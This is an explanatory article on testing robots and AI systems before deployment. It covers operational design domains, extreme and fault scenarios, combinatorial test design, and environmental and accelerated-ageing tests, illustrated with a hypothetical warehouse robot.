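# Testing AI and robotic systems under normal and extreme conditions before deployment

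## What pre-deployment testing is for

Pre-deployment testing means running an AI system or a robot under chosen conditions, and recording what it does, before anyone depends on it. Engineers do it to find failures while they are still easy to fix, and to gather evidence on whether the system is safe enough to use. It applies to physical AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a driverless car, a drone or a robot arm. It also applies to software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, such as answering customers or trading shares.

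A test campaign can cover only some of the practically endless conditions a system could meet. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which the makers designed the system, such as places, weather, speeds and people nearby. A driverless shuttle's ODD might be four streets, in daylight, without snow, at up to 40 km/h. The test envelope is the range of conditions that the tests actually covered, and it can be unintentionally narrower than the ODD. Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, in *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, studied a ten-month test campaign on a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps and must switch them off when a person comes near. The engineers varied the person's distance, angle and posture with some care, but they ran all their planned tests of person detection in the same room, in natural light, with one person to detect.

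Each test runs a scenario, which is a description of events with adjustable values. For example, in the scenario "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van," a tester can change the van's position and the pedestrian's speed between runs.

### Normal, extreme and faulty conditions

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully driverless vehicles, divides scenarios into nominal, critical and failure. Roughly the same split works for any robot or agent. One example is a robot that carries food around a restaurant at no more than 0.8 metres per second, which is the running example in *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing. A hypothetical software example is an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop.

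A normal condition is one that occurs often in the system's intended use. For example, the robot takes a plate from the kitchen to a table, past chairs and waiters, or the refund agent gets a polite email with a valid order number. Tests under these conditions show whether the system does its job and how reliably. They also matter for safety because exposure (how often a condition occurs in real use) is high. A robot that drops one plate in a thousand will, at 200 deliveries a day, drop one every five days on average.

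An extreme condition lies at or past the edge of the ODD, or combines rare and demanding circumstances inside it. For example, low sun might shine into the robot's camera while the floor is wet and two children run across its path, or the refund agent might get a 300-page attachment about an order that the shop has already half refunded in another currency. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* gives a real example from trading, where testers put algorithms through violent market swings to check that the shutdown procedures start when they should. These tests show where performance begins to fall and how steeply. Stopping or asking for help is often the right result, so a tester who counts only finished tasks will mark good behaviour as failure.

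Testing also covers faults inside the system. The robot's camera might stop working halfway to the table. The database might time out after the refund agent sends a payment, and the agent must then avoid paying twice. The Commission defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour. A fault test shows whether the fault causes a failure. It also exercises the fallback, which is what a system does to reach a safer state when it cannot continue normally. For a driverless vehicle, the fallback is usually a manoeuvre that ends with the vehicle stopped somewhere stable.

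Fallbacks can themselves cause harm. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the street. The taxi's perception software had misread the situation, and its planning software then pulled the car over. Pulling over is sensible in most emergencies, but this car should have stayed where it was because the pedestrian was underneath it.

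### Verification, validation and assurance

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is right for the intended use. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product, a formula that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats.

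If an instrument shows that the restaurant robot never exceeds its speed limit of 0.8 metres per second, the engineers have verified that requirement. If that speed turns out to be too fast for a robot carrying hot soup past a toddler, the robot still fails validation, and more speed measurements will not reveal the problem. Verification and validation therefore require different people and places. NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, assigns verification tests mainly to engineers and technicians in a controlled environment, where they can trace a failure to its cause. Validation requires typical users and realistic conditions.

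Safety assurance goes a step further and means having justified confidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Test results contribute to that confidence but aren't enough to establish it. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems, warns in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that "we tested a lot" and "we saw no failures" can both mislead, because ordinary testing mostly covers uneventful cases. For example, a robot that hits someone once in 300 deliveries on average has about a 72% chance of completing 100 deliveries without a collision.

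People also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because tests cannot determine that. The European Commission, for example, calls a driverless vehicle's risk unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD). This standard makes the ODD part of the safety claim, because low risk on four dry streets in daylight is little evidence of low risk on a fifth street at night. Assurance therefore usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

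### Why learned systems are harder to test

Yang and colleagues divide the history of robots into three generations. From the 1950s to the 1970s, robots repeated fixed motions without sensing anything. From the 1970s to the 2000s, they had sensors and followed if-then rules. Since the 2010s, they have increasingly learned their behaviour from data. A robot's policy, the program that turns what it senses into actions, is now often a trained neural network. One common type, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the tray" and outputs robot movements.

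A tester can read a program made of if-then rules. If the rule is "stop when the laser measures less than 50 centimetres", the tester tries 49 and 51 and has good reason to expect that 30 will behave like 49. In this method, called equivalence partitioning, software testers divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and test a few members of each. A trained network has no written 50-centimetre rule. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and nothing in them marks where one class ends and the next begins.

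Testers still have to partition the possible inputs. The engineers whom Ortega and colleagues interviewed did so for the disinfection robot's person detector, which is a neural network. They based their boundaries on the sensors' range, the distance at which ultraviolet light stops being dangerous, and their own experience. Those choices are sensible, but the network's own boundaries may be elsewhere, such as between a person in a dark coat and one in a pale coat, and the test plan would not cover that difference.

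DNV points out that near the edge of safe operation, a slight change in conditions can turn a safe outcome into a failure. This is also true of conventional machines, but engineers can often calculate where that edge lies. With a VLA, a different lamp or a reworded instruction may change the robot's movement, and testers can only find out by trying.

Retraining a network makes these problems worse because it changes the design. According to NASA, engineers need to verify a design only once, however many units they build, "as long as the design doesn't change". Retraining may fix the failure that prompted it but introduce another in a task that used to work, so engineers can't assume that earlier test results apply to the retrained network. The European Commission's rules include an identification number for the software relevant to a vehicle's approval, which makes it clear which version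 the evidence covers but doesn't reduce the repeat testing needed. A field campaign can take ten months, and a team can retrain a network in far less time.

A trained policy has one advantage over hardware in testing, because its makers can copy the software exactly into a thousand robots and run the same copy in as many simulations as they can pay for. Motors and gearboxes vary from unit to unit, so NASA also runs a smaller set of acceptance tests on each unit it builds.

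It can also be unclear what counts as passing. Every test case needs an expected outcome, and Chur and colleagues note that this is hard to specify in changeable surroundings. For example, the robot might reach the table but make a guest step back, and testers would have to decide whether that counts as a pass. The disinfection robot's engineers dealt with this problem by collecting performance data first, then using it to set thresholds.

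### From the bench to limited release

Testing usually moves through a series of settings, each closer to real use and harder to control than the last.

Engineers use component bench tests to check one part by itself. In one such test, the disinfection robot stood still at a measured distance while one of its cameras faced a person or a poster. These tests are quick and repeatable, and a failure has few possible causes. However, they miss problems that arise from interactions between parts. The San Francisco accident began with a perception error that led to harm through the planner's response, and a bench test of either part alone could easily have missed the combination.

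Simulation tests the parts together in a virtual world. Testers can run scenes that would be too dangerous or too slow to stage in reality, repeat them exactly, and rerun the whole set after each software change. Most of the research is on simulation. Chur and colleagues classified 43 papers as dealing mainly with simulated testing and 13 with real-world testing. Simulators model friction, bending materials and noisy sensors imperfectly, so a system may behave differently in the real world. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

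Tests in a laboratory or on a closed track use the real machine under real physics. Testers can move a dummy pedestrian into the path of a real car to test its braking without hurting anyone. But each run takes time and staff, so testers can do far fewer runs than in simulation, and they can stage only the situations they have thought of.

A supervised field trial fills part of that gap. The system runs where it will be used, watched by people who can step in. Ortega and colleagues found that unscripted field sessions, in which a developer tried to break the robot, turned up cases that the formal risk assessment could have missed. Field testing also exposed hardware faults, which accounted for most of the 16 incident reports the team filed. But engineers have less control in the field. They can't produce rare events on demand, no two runs are the same, and the team's engineers could not create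 the odd situations they most wanted to see. A supervisor who steps in also prevents the outcome the test might have revealed, so someone has to judge what would have happened.

In a limited release, the makers put a few units into real service in a restricted area or for a restricted set of tasks. The system is exposed for the first time to conditions as often as they occur in real use, among people who have no interest in testing it. Those people also suffer the consequences of whatever the earlier stages missed. A precedent from military aviation is the C-17 transport plane, which entered service while it was still being tested, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flight-Test Transformation* describes. Crews were allowed to do more demanding flying as the testers cleared it.

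Software agents go through similar stages, but they are tested in a sandboxed copy of the company's systems instead of on a track, and the limited release goes to a small share of customers. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules on automated driving will require vehicle manufacturers to show safe design "through simulation, track testing, and real-world trials". The rules are not yet in force. According to the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, they count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

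Good teams move back and forth between stages of testing. The disinfection robot's developers used real surroundings in component tests early on, and saved awkward cases from the field for later planned tests.

### Where the practice comes from

Flight testers learned decades ago, through accidents, to start with easy conditions and work outward in small steps. The main danger was flutter, a vibration in which the airflow and the flexing structure drive each other until something breaks. Kehoe (1995) writes in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* that pilots at first flew a new aircraft to its top speed and watched whether it held together. In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe tried a more careful method. He shook the aircraft in flight with a rotating off-centre weight, measured how strongly it vibrated, then went a little faster and measured again. Because the vibration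 grows sharply as the aircraft approaches its flutter speed, a tester could in principle stop before reaching it.

Early flight testing for flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration, worked until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during tests. Investigators blamed weak shaking equipment and poor instruments. Kehoe describes a clearer case from the 1950s. Test pilots jolted a tail fin with sharp rudder movements and found no flutter. When testers used small rockets instead, flutter began 5 knots below the speed the aircraft had already reached in the earlier test. The rudder movements had been too weak to trigger it. Anyone who reads a robot's test report that shows no faults should probably ask how severe the tests were.

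The stepwise method is still in use. NASA (2026) describes flying its experimental X-59 jet faster and higher while checking safety and performance, a process known as envelope expansion. AIN (2026) reported a plan to fly blocks of test points up to 43,000 feet and Mach 0.95, keeping the landing gear down until the fifth flight. According to NASA (2026), the aircraft reached that altitude and speed in two flights in April and later flew faster than sound.

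Robot testers can copy flight testing's gradual steps by starting in an empty room, adding furniture and then people, and raising the speed limit as results come in. But only some of the reasoning behind those steps carries over. In flight testing, risk rises roughly with airspeed, and damping (the rate at which vibrations die away) usually falls before a failure. Even so, Kehoe calls it questionable to predict the next test point from the last, because stability can vanish within a few knots. A learned policy may fail without a similar warning sign, and there may be no measure like airspeed that orders its test conditions by risk. For example, testers don't know in advance which of two unfamiliar kitchens is riskier.

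The other ancestor is environmental testing, in which engineers heat, freeze, soak and shake equipment to see whether it survives. USAF (1965) traces the US Air Force's procedures back to a specification of December 1945. Their best-known descendant is MIL-STD-810, a US military standard first issued in 1962. *Treatise Helps Users Interpret and Apply MIL-STD-810* (2005) summarises an account by the standard's historian, Herbert Egbert, who warns against taking laboratory results as final proof. A humidity chamber, for example, can reproduce heat and damp but not insects or mould. Trials in arctic, desert and tropical places uncovered many critical problems that laboratory tests had missed.

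A test can be severe without being realistic. The 1962 humidity test ran for ten days and reached 71 °C at 95% humidity, a combination that Egbert considers unrealistic. Manufacturers complained that such tests raised costs and led them to "design to pass the test rather than design to survive the real environment". One sentence in the standard's first edition let users adapt the tests to expected conditions, but few did. From the 1983 edition on, users were asked to first work out which environments the equipment would encounter over its lifetime, then derive the tests from them.

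## Choosing the conditions to test

Robot makers, like users of MIL-STD-810, should start from the conditions their machine will meet. They have more kinds of condition to consider, because people, light and clutter affect a robot as much as heat and damp do. Suppose a warehouse robot has a wheeled base and an arm. It fetches boxes from shelves, drives to a packing area beside the loading dock and hands each box to a worker. "Hands boxes to workers" describes the robot's intended use, but it can't be tested directly. The makers have to turn it into limits, then conditions, and finally a list of test runs with a place for each.

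### Writing down the limits

Engineers usually start from an existing taxonomy, a tree of conditions that they can use as a checklist. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), contains one for driverless vehicles. Its top-level categories are scenery (fixed features such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (weather, dust, light and radio connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Much of this also applies to a warehouse, and the standard's list of zones includes freight distribution centres. For the warehouse robot, scenery means aisles, ramps and floor surfaces, and the dynamic elements are mostly workers and forklifts.

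*A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) uses a different tree, with six top-level categories, one of them for connectivity alone. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, compares several such trees and finds a lot of overlap, but points out that none can guarantee completeness. The team still has to ask what its own robot is bad at. According to Hawkins, a machine may be limited because it misreads its surroundings, for example when low sun dazzles a camera, or because it can't act reliably, for example when water lengthens its stopping distance.

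Each limit needs a number. In ISO's example, the ODD of a vehicle that can cope only with light rain should specify rainfall below 2.5 mm an hour, because an ODD that just includes "rainfall" also includes cloudbursts. Similarly, saying that the warehouse robot "works on wet floors" includes floors with puddles. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which applies the idea to farm machines, names "fuzzy" boundaries as a problem to avoid. Limits can also depend on each other. ISO describes a vehicle with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry conditions and 40 km/h in rain. The warehouse robot might drive at 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor and 0.8 on a damp one.

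In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a companion to the ODD called the operating envelope specification. An ODD describes the conditions the makers designed for, whereas the specification would describe the driving environment itself, in a structured form that engineers can use in calculations. According to Ed Griffor of NIST, measurements of the environment can help define both the test scenarios and their acceptance criteria, such as how far a vehicle must stay from obstacles.

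Engineers can set a pass mark for the warehouse robot's test if they measure the friction coefficient μ of the packing-area floor instead of just writing "wet". If the wheels brake as hard as the floor allows, the stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot stops in 19 centimetres where μ is 0.6 and in 57 centimetres where μ is 0.2. It would therefore hit a worker standing 40 centimetres away only on the more slippery patch.

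ISO calls the conditions at the site the target operational domain. They often go beyond the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system was designed for. For example, a leaking roof can leave puddles that the makers didn't allow for. The system then needs other protection, such as a fallback for when it leaves its limits. Floods exposed a gap of this kind for driverless taxis.

### Adding hazards and misuse

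Engineers can use failure mode and effects analysis to find out which conditions could hurt someone, which a taxonomy doesn't show. They ask how each part of the system could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. Thorn and colleagues did this for a representative automated driving system. Most of the failures resulted from missing information, for instance from a broken sensor, or poor information, such as late data. They also proposed building each test from four elements: a manoeuvre, a set of operational design domain (ODD) conditions, objects or events that need a response, and failures. One test might combine a lane change, rain, a car in the blind spot and a failed radar.

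The warehouse robot is dangerous mainly when it hands a box to a worker. If the planning software runs on a server elsewhere in the building, a late message could make the gripper hold on while the worker pulls, or let go after the worker has stepped back. A wide box could hide the worker's hands from the camera. Wireless delay and box width therefore belong on the list of conditions to test, although a taxonomy of road conditions would not include box width.

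People will also use the robot in ways its makers didn't intend. They will overload it, ride on it, grab boxes while it is moving and hang jackets over its camera. Partly for this reason, ISO calls for tests outside the ODD, including a check that the system won't turn on when someone tries to start it there. Some misuse comes from ignorance, and ASAM, an industry standards association, stresses that users need to know a system's true capabilities and limits. Workers may overload the robot because they don't know about its 15 kg limit, so the team should also test whether they understand the label.

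### Finding out how often conditions occur

For the warehouse, stock records give the weight of every box, door logs show when the dock stood open, and a few weeks of camera footage can show how many people gather near the handover point. Weather records give only the rain that fell outside, so someone has to estimate how much of it reaches the floor on tyres and shoes. For roads, researchers at Virginia Tech have worked to quantify operating conditions by ODD element, with funding from NIST. The warehouse records all predate the robot, and workers may crowd round a new machine or learn to avoid it, so the team should expect to count people again after it arrives.

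A test score is hard to interpret without knowing how often each condition occurs in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both measurements are correct, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by reweighting the results.

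The warehouse team should therefore use the hazard analysis to choose which conditions to test, and weight each result by exposure. Suppose the robot completes 99.9% of handovers on a dry floor and 95% on a wet one. If half the test runs use a wet floor, the raw success rate is 97.5%. If the floor is wet for only 2% of real handovers, the success rate in service should be about 99.8%. The team was still right to spend half its runs on the wet floor, because those runs provide most of the information.

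### Setting levels, and how far past the limit to go

The table gives eight of the team's factors, with invented figures. Each has a typical level, a demanding level inside the ODD, a level at the ODD's limit and a level past it.

| Factor | Typical | Demanding | At the limit | Past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water on the floor | none | damp from mopping | thin film | puddle |
| Box weight | 3 kg | 10 kg | 15 kg | 22 kg |
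| Light at the handover point | 400 lux | 200 lux | 100 lux | 20 lux |
| People within 3 metres | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Box width | 30 cm | 45 cm | 60 cm | 75 cm |
| Worker's approach | standing still | slow walk | brisk walk | running |
| Air temperature | 18 °C | 10 °C | 5 °C | −5 °C |
| Wireless delay | 20 ms | 100 ms | 300 ms | connection lost |

The table is simplified. Light, for example, has a limit at each end, because direct sun through the dock door can blind a camera as completely as darkness can. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a minimum set of scenarios that includes the lower and upper limits of every range and separate tests for malfunctions.

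One reason to test past a stated limit is to measure the margin, the distance between that limit and the point where the machine fails. The margin has to cover known errors. If the limit is 15 kg and the robot's scale can read 10% low, a 16.5 kg box can register as under 15 kg, so the arm must be able to hold 16.5 kg safely. Wear and differences between units require a larger margin. Sometimes designers choose a multiple of the limit instead. *RLE-Bench* (2026), a set of robot engineering tasks for AI coding agents, includes a mobile base that must carry a 1 kg load with any of three arms, and the margin test doubles the load.

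Testers also want to see how performance declines beyond the stated limit. They might load the arm with 16, 18, 20 and 22 kg. If it slows down and sags a little at 18 kg, the 15 kg limit seems to leave enough margin. If it works perfectly at 16 kg but drops the box at 18 kg, the limit is too close to the point of failure, even though the robot passed every test within it. Engineers call a gradual decline graceful degradation, and they can design for it. Thorn and colleagues list reduced speed, a smaller ODD and fewer permitted manoeuvres as ways for a driverless car to keep operating safely after a fault.

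Then the robot has to recognise that it has crossed a limit. ISO wants a system to detect an approaching limit early enough to react, whether by stopping safely, calling on a person or switching to a reduced mode. A test at a fixed 20 lux doesn't check this, so testers need to change the conditions during the test until they pass the limit. Dusk darkens the packing area over half an hour, long enough to finish a delivery, but a power cut darkens it at once, perhaps while the robot and a worker are both holding the box.

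Engineers need separate runs to test a system's safety margin and its ability to recognize conditions beyond its limits. With the overload check on, a robot arm should refuse a 22 kg box, so the run doesn't test the arm's strength. To learn what would happen if the check failed, engineers have to switch it off and keep everyone away from the arm.

How extreme the test conditions should be depends mostly on what can happen at the site. In this imaginary warehouse, the heaviest box in stock weighs 22 kg, the emergency lighting provides 20 lux, and the temperature drops to −5 °C on a winter night if the dock door is stuck open. Testing much beyond these limits would repeat the mistake of the 1962 humidity test.

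### From 65,536 combinations to a few dozen runs

Eight factors with four levels each have 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. At five minutes a run, one robot working day and night would need more than seven months to try them all.

Combinatorial testing avoids this problem. It relies on a finding in NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that most software failures depend on one or two factors, and progressively fewer depend on three, four or more. NIST has seen no failure that depended on more than six. So testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of levels from two different factors (a thin film of water with a 15 kg box, for example) occurs in at least one run. The list of runs is called a covering array. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) defines the general version, which covers every combination of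 levels for any t factors instead of two.

Eight factors with four levels each form 28 pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so the team has 28 × 16 = 448 combinations to cover. Each run covers 28 of them, one for each pair of factors, so the team needs at least 448/28 = 16 runs.

Sixteen runs are too few for eight factors. They would be enough only if no pair of levels occurred twice, which would mean each level occurred in exactly four runs. Any given run would then share its floor level with three other runs, its box weight with three more, and so on for every factor. These groups of three could not overlap, because a run in two of them would repeat a pair. The 15 other runs are therefore enough for only five factors. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) combines computer searches with earlier results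 to put the minimum for eight factors at 21 or 22 runs. Twenty-two runs of five minutes each take less than two hours.

Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose the robot drops a box only when its wheels are on a film of water, the box weighs 15 kg, and the worker arrives at a brisk walk and pulls. Three factors with four levels each have 64 combinations, and 22 runs can include at most 22 of them, so the tests will probably miss this one. NIST recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. With four levels per factor, that takes at least 4⁴ = 256 runs for four factors and 4⁶ = 4,096 for six, which is realistic in simulation but rarely on a real robot.

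NIST's evidence comes mainly from conventional software, where a bug is often in a branch of the program that a few particular values trigger. A neural network has no such branches, and its failures could depend on many small details at once. Pairs are still a reasonable place to start. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate, counts pairs because driving failures often come from an interaction between the context and the vehicle's behaviour.

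A learned policy may also succeed on one run and fail on the next in what looks like the same situation. If the robot drops the box one time in 20 under some pair of conditions, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The team therefore needs to repeat runs, at least for the pairs that worry it most.

A quarter of the levels in the table are past the limit, so an average run would contain two of them, and only about one run in ten would contain none. A robot that works properly would refuse or stop in nearly every run, so the testers would learn very little about ordinary handovers. It is better to cover the pairs among the first three levels of each factor, for which the results of Kokkala and colleagues give a minimum of 13 runs. The team can then push one factor at a time past its limit, starting from three different ordinary situations. This adds 24 runs, for a total of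 37 before repeats.

### Conditions that occur together

Factors are seldom independent, though listing them separately makes it easy to treat them as if they were. On a wet December afternoon, the floor by the dock is slippery, the light is poor and late lorries bring a crowd of workers, all for related reasons. Suppose the floor is wet 5% of the time, the light is poor 10% of the time and the packing area is crowded 10% of the time. If these were independent, all three would coincide 0.05% of the time, or two hours in a working year of 4,000. If two-fifths of the wet hours are also dark and crowded, the figure is 80 hours. The separate percentages are the same in both cases, so testers can tell them apart only with logs that record the conditions together, hour by hour.

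Two factors can also produce a condition that neither of them names. A film of water at −5 °C is ice.

To account for dependence between conditions, Wiesbrock's method has testers specify how often each condition occurs overall and describe how one affects another, such as temperatures being higher in summer. An algorithm then completes a Bayesian network, a graph of how the probability of each condition depends on others, because writing out all the conditional probabilities by hand would be unmanageable for a large operational design domain (ODD). Testers can then use the network to draw random test cases in realistic proportions.

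Some dependencies are physical and let testers exclude combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, worked with VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. In their scenarios, one aircraft flies level and the other can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute, so it can close a vertical gap by only 533 feet in ten seconds. A near miss means coming within 100 feet, so a pair more than 633 feet apart vertically with ten seconds to go is safe. The team excluded such combinations, along with those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, and reduced 192,000 combinations to 76,416. The first exclusion follows from arithmetic, but the second is more debatable because a wrong instruction could turn two separating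 aircraft back towards each other.

They also checked how much of this space their earlier simulations had covered. The data had 1.97 million rows but covered just 3.36% of the original combinations and 2.62% of the reduced set, so even a huge number of tests can cover little of the ODD. Because one data point is enough for a combination to count as covered, full coverage would show only that each combination had been tested at least once. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient.

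The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for test data that is both complete and representative, and these aims conflict. Completeness means testing rare combinations of conditions as carefully as common ones, but a representative sample contains few rare combinations. The warehouse team can meet both aims by using the 37 runs for coverage and a separate random sample, with conditions in realistic proportions, to estimate the success rate.

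### Conditions that matter to the network

People chose every factor listed so far because they thought it mattered. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that this is a serious weakness when the system is a learned one. Engineers build the parts of a conventional machine for a stated range of conditions, simple sensors can detect when it leaves that range, and its operator sees the world much as its designers do. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and it may be affected by differences that people would never list. Their examples are an object detector that labelled street art as a bus and the driverless test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The woman was pushing a bicycle, and the car's software kept changing its classification of her and losing track of her path.

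They think a more detailed ODD and more test cases will close a few gaps at best, and may create false confidence. They would rather investigate the trained network to find out where it actually works, then protect the whole system against the gaps. They would retrain the network only when a gap is dangerous and nothing else can deal with it. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate what goes on inside the network into terms a safety engineer can use.

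A team can revise an operational design domain (ODD) after first writing it. Hawkins recommends starting coarse and adding detail where experience shows that the system is sensitive, for example to particular kinds of light. Wiesbrock's rule for when to stop is the "uniformity hypothesis", the assumption behind equivalence partitioning that the system behaves the same way for every case in a category. If the robot detects standing workers but misses crouching ones, "worker" is too broad a category and the team should split it. This approach helps only after someone has noticed that the system behaves differently within a category.

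Adding factors also takes few extra runs. Covering all pairs of eight three-level factors takes 13 runs, and Kokkala and colleagues report that 20 such factors need 15. With two extra runs, the warehouse team could add twelve factors that a human supervisor would consider irrelevant, such as the colour of workers' clothes, shiny tape on the boxes and posters of people on the wall. Automated search can look for failures without a list of suspected factors.

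Stefani and colleagues concede part of the objection. Inputs that look different to people may be represented almost identically inside a network, and inputs that look alike may be represented very differently, so covering the ODD doesn't cover what the network has learned. They see the two kinds of coverage as complementary. That seems right, because people also need the ODD to decide when to run a system, and no analysis of a network can replace it for that purpose. A warehouse manager deciding whether to run the robot today can act on "no standing water" but not on a limit expressed in the network's internal numbers. Ryan and McDermid argue persuasively that a fully covered ODD proves little, but they don't offer a replacement for the ODD.

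### Deciding where to run each test

The last step is to assign each test to a simulator, a laboratory rig, a track or the field. In *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) automate part of this decision. They describe each test and each test environment in the same format, which lists the ODD conditions and four ratings from low to high. The ratings cover how well the environment protects people from harm, how complex a test it can handle, how faithfully it reproduces the surroundings and how faithfully it reproduces the system under test. A program then compares what each test requires with what each environment can provide.

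The researchers tried this on a lorry that reverses itself to a loading bay while a fixed camera watches for people behind it. The system works in daylight, so low sun can shine into the camera. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, lets testers put the sun anywhere, but it doesn't reproduce lens glare reliably. They therefore wrote a rule that lowers the simulator's rating when the sun is within 10 degrees of the horizon and within 10 degrees of a particular compass direction. The program rejected CARLA for a glare test and accepted a rig with a scale-model lorry and real hardware.

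The rule worked because the researchers already knew that the simulator was bad at glare. If the simulator had a weakness that nobody had discovered, the program would still approve it, and the test would produce a misleading pass. The comparison also checks only whether a number is at or below a maximum, so it works poorly for factors that also have a minimum, such as temperature. It also leaves out cost and scheduling, which in practice decide many allocations.

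For the warehouse robot, engineers can use the simulator to test the thousands of four-way and six-way combinations of conditions, and the runs in which a worker sprints at the arm. They can test wireless delays on a bench with the real computer and radio. Testing crowding requires a supervised trial at the site, because simulated workers don't lean in to watch a new machine as real workers do. To test wheel grip on a wet floor and the tug of a person's hands on a 15 kg box, engineers need the real robot in a test hall, with a dummy or a force rig in place of the worker until they trust the gripper.

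## Testing the robot's body: heat, cold, wear and contact

Heat, cold, water and wear affect a robot's body regardless of its software, so engineers can test for them with methods developed for conventional machines. The results also matter for the software, because a policy trained with sharp images and tight joints must still work if two winters beside a dock door blur the images and loosen the joints.

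### Chambers, spray and shaking

A temperature chamber is an insulated cabinet or room that engineers can heat and cool on a schedule. To test the warehouse robot at −5 °C, they switch it off, hold the chamber at that temperature for several hours until the core of the battery is cold, then start the robot and have it lift boxes. The first minutes are usually the hardest because the grease has thickened, the battery delivers less current, and the motors haven't warmed up yet. A robot that is already running when it enters the cold may never experience those conditions.

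Repeated heating and cooling can crack a joint that would last for years at a steady temperature, because metal, plastic and solder expand by different amounts. Water can also condense on the robot's camera lens when it drives from the freezing dock into the warm packing area. A test at constant temperature and humidity would not produce this condensation, so engineers need to program the transition as well as the two end points.

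Manufacturers rate a robot's resistance to dust and water with a two-digit IP (ingress protection) code. The first digit covers dust and the second water. An IP54 robot lets in too little dust to do harm and withstands splashes from any direction. An IP67 robot keeps dust out entirely and typically survives half an hour under a metre of water. Laboratories usually test a new machine, using fine talc and fresh water. In service, a cleaner may use hot detergent on a robot whose seals have flexed for two years, so a careful team does the ageing and vibration tests first and then sprays the same unit.

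In a vibration test, engineers bolt the robot to a shaker table. They sweep slowly through the frequencies to find resonances, where a small push produces a large movement, and then replay vibration recorded at the site, such as the jolts from joints in a concrete floor. Shaking can shift a camera bracket by one degree, which is harder to notice than a loose screw but moves the apparent position of a box two metres away by 3.5 centimetres, perhaps enough for a learned policy to miss its grip. After the shaking, the team should have the robot pick up boxes, not just check that it switches on.

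Engineers test for electromagnetic interference in a shielded room, where antennas expose the robot to strong radio fields across a wide range of frequencies. They also discharge static electricity into its casing and briefly interrupt its power. ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for industrial robot applications, puts its electromagnetic requirements among the clauses on safety functions, such as speed monitoring (ISO, 2025). That placement seems right, because interference that garbles a stop command can injure someone. The pass criterion should state what the robot may do under interference, such as pause, and what it must never do, such as move without a command.

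### Compressing years into weeks

An endurance run repeats a movement until something wears out or the rig completes a planned number of cycles. If the warehouse robot's gripper closes 500 times a day, 250 days a year, it closes 625,000 times in five years. A rig that closes it every four seconds can complete the run in 29 days. Because the rig skips the idle time between boxes, the motor never cools and may burn out in a way that it wouldn't in service. Rust that would form over idle weekends also has little time to appear.

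Some parts age even when the robot stands still. Capacitors dry out and rubber seals harden through slow chemical or physical changes, which heat speeds up. Engineers estimate by how much with the Arrhenius acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

Here Ea is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process depends on temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and both temperatures are in kelvins. Suppose the activation energy is 0.7 eV, a common assumption for electronics, and a part will be used at 25 °C (298.15 K) but is tested at 85 °C (358.15 K). Ea/k is then 8,123 K, and 1/298.15 − 1/358.15 is 0.000562 per kelvin. Their product is 4.56, so the acceleration factor is exp(4.56), or about 96. By this estimate, 1,000 hours in the test chamber age the part as much as 96,000 hours of use, or nearly eleven years.

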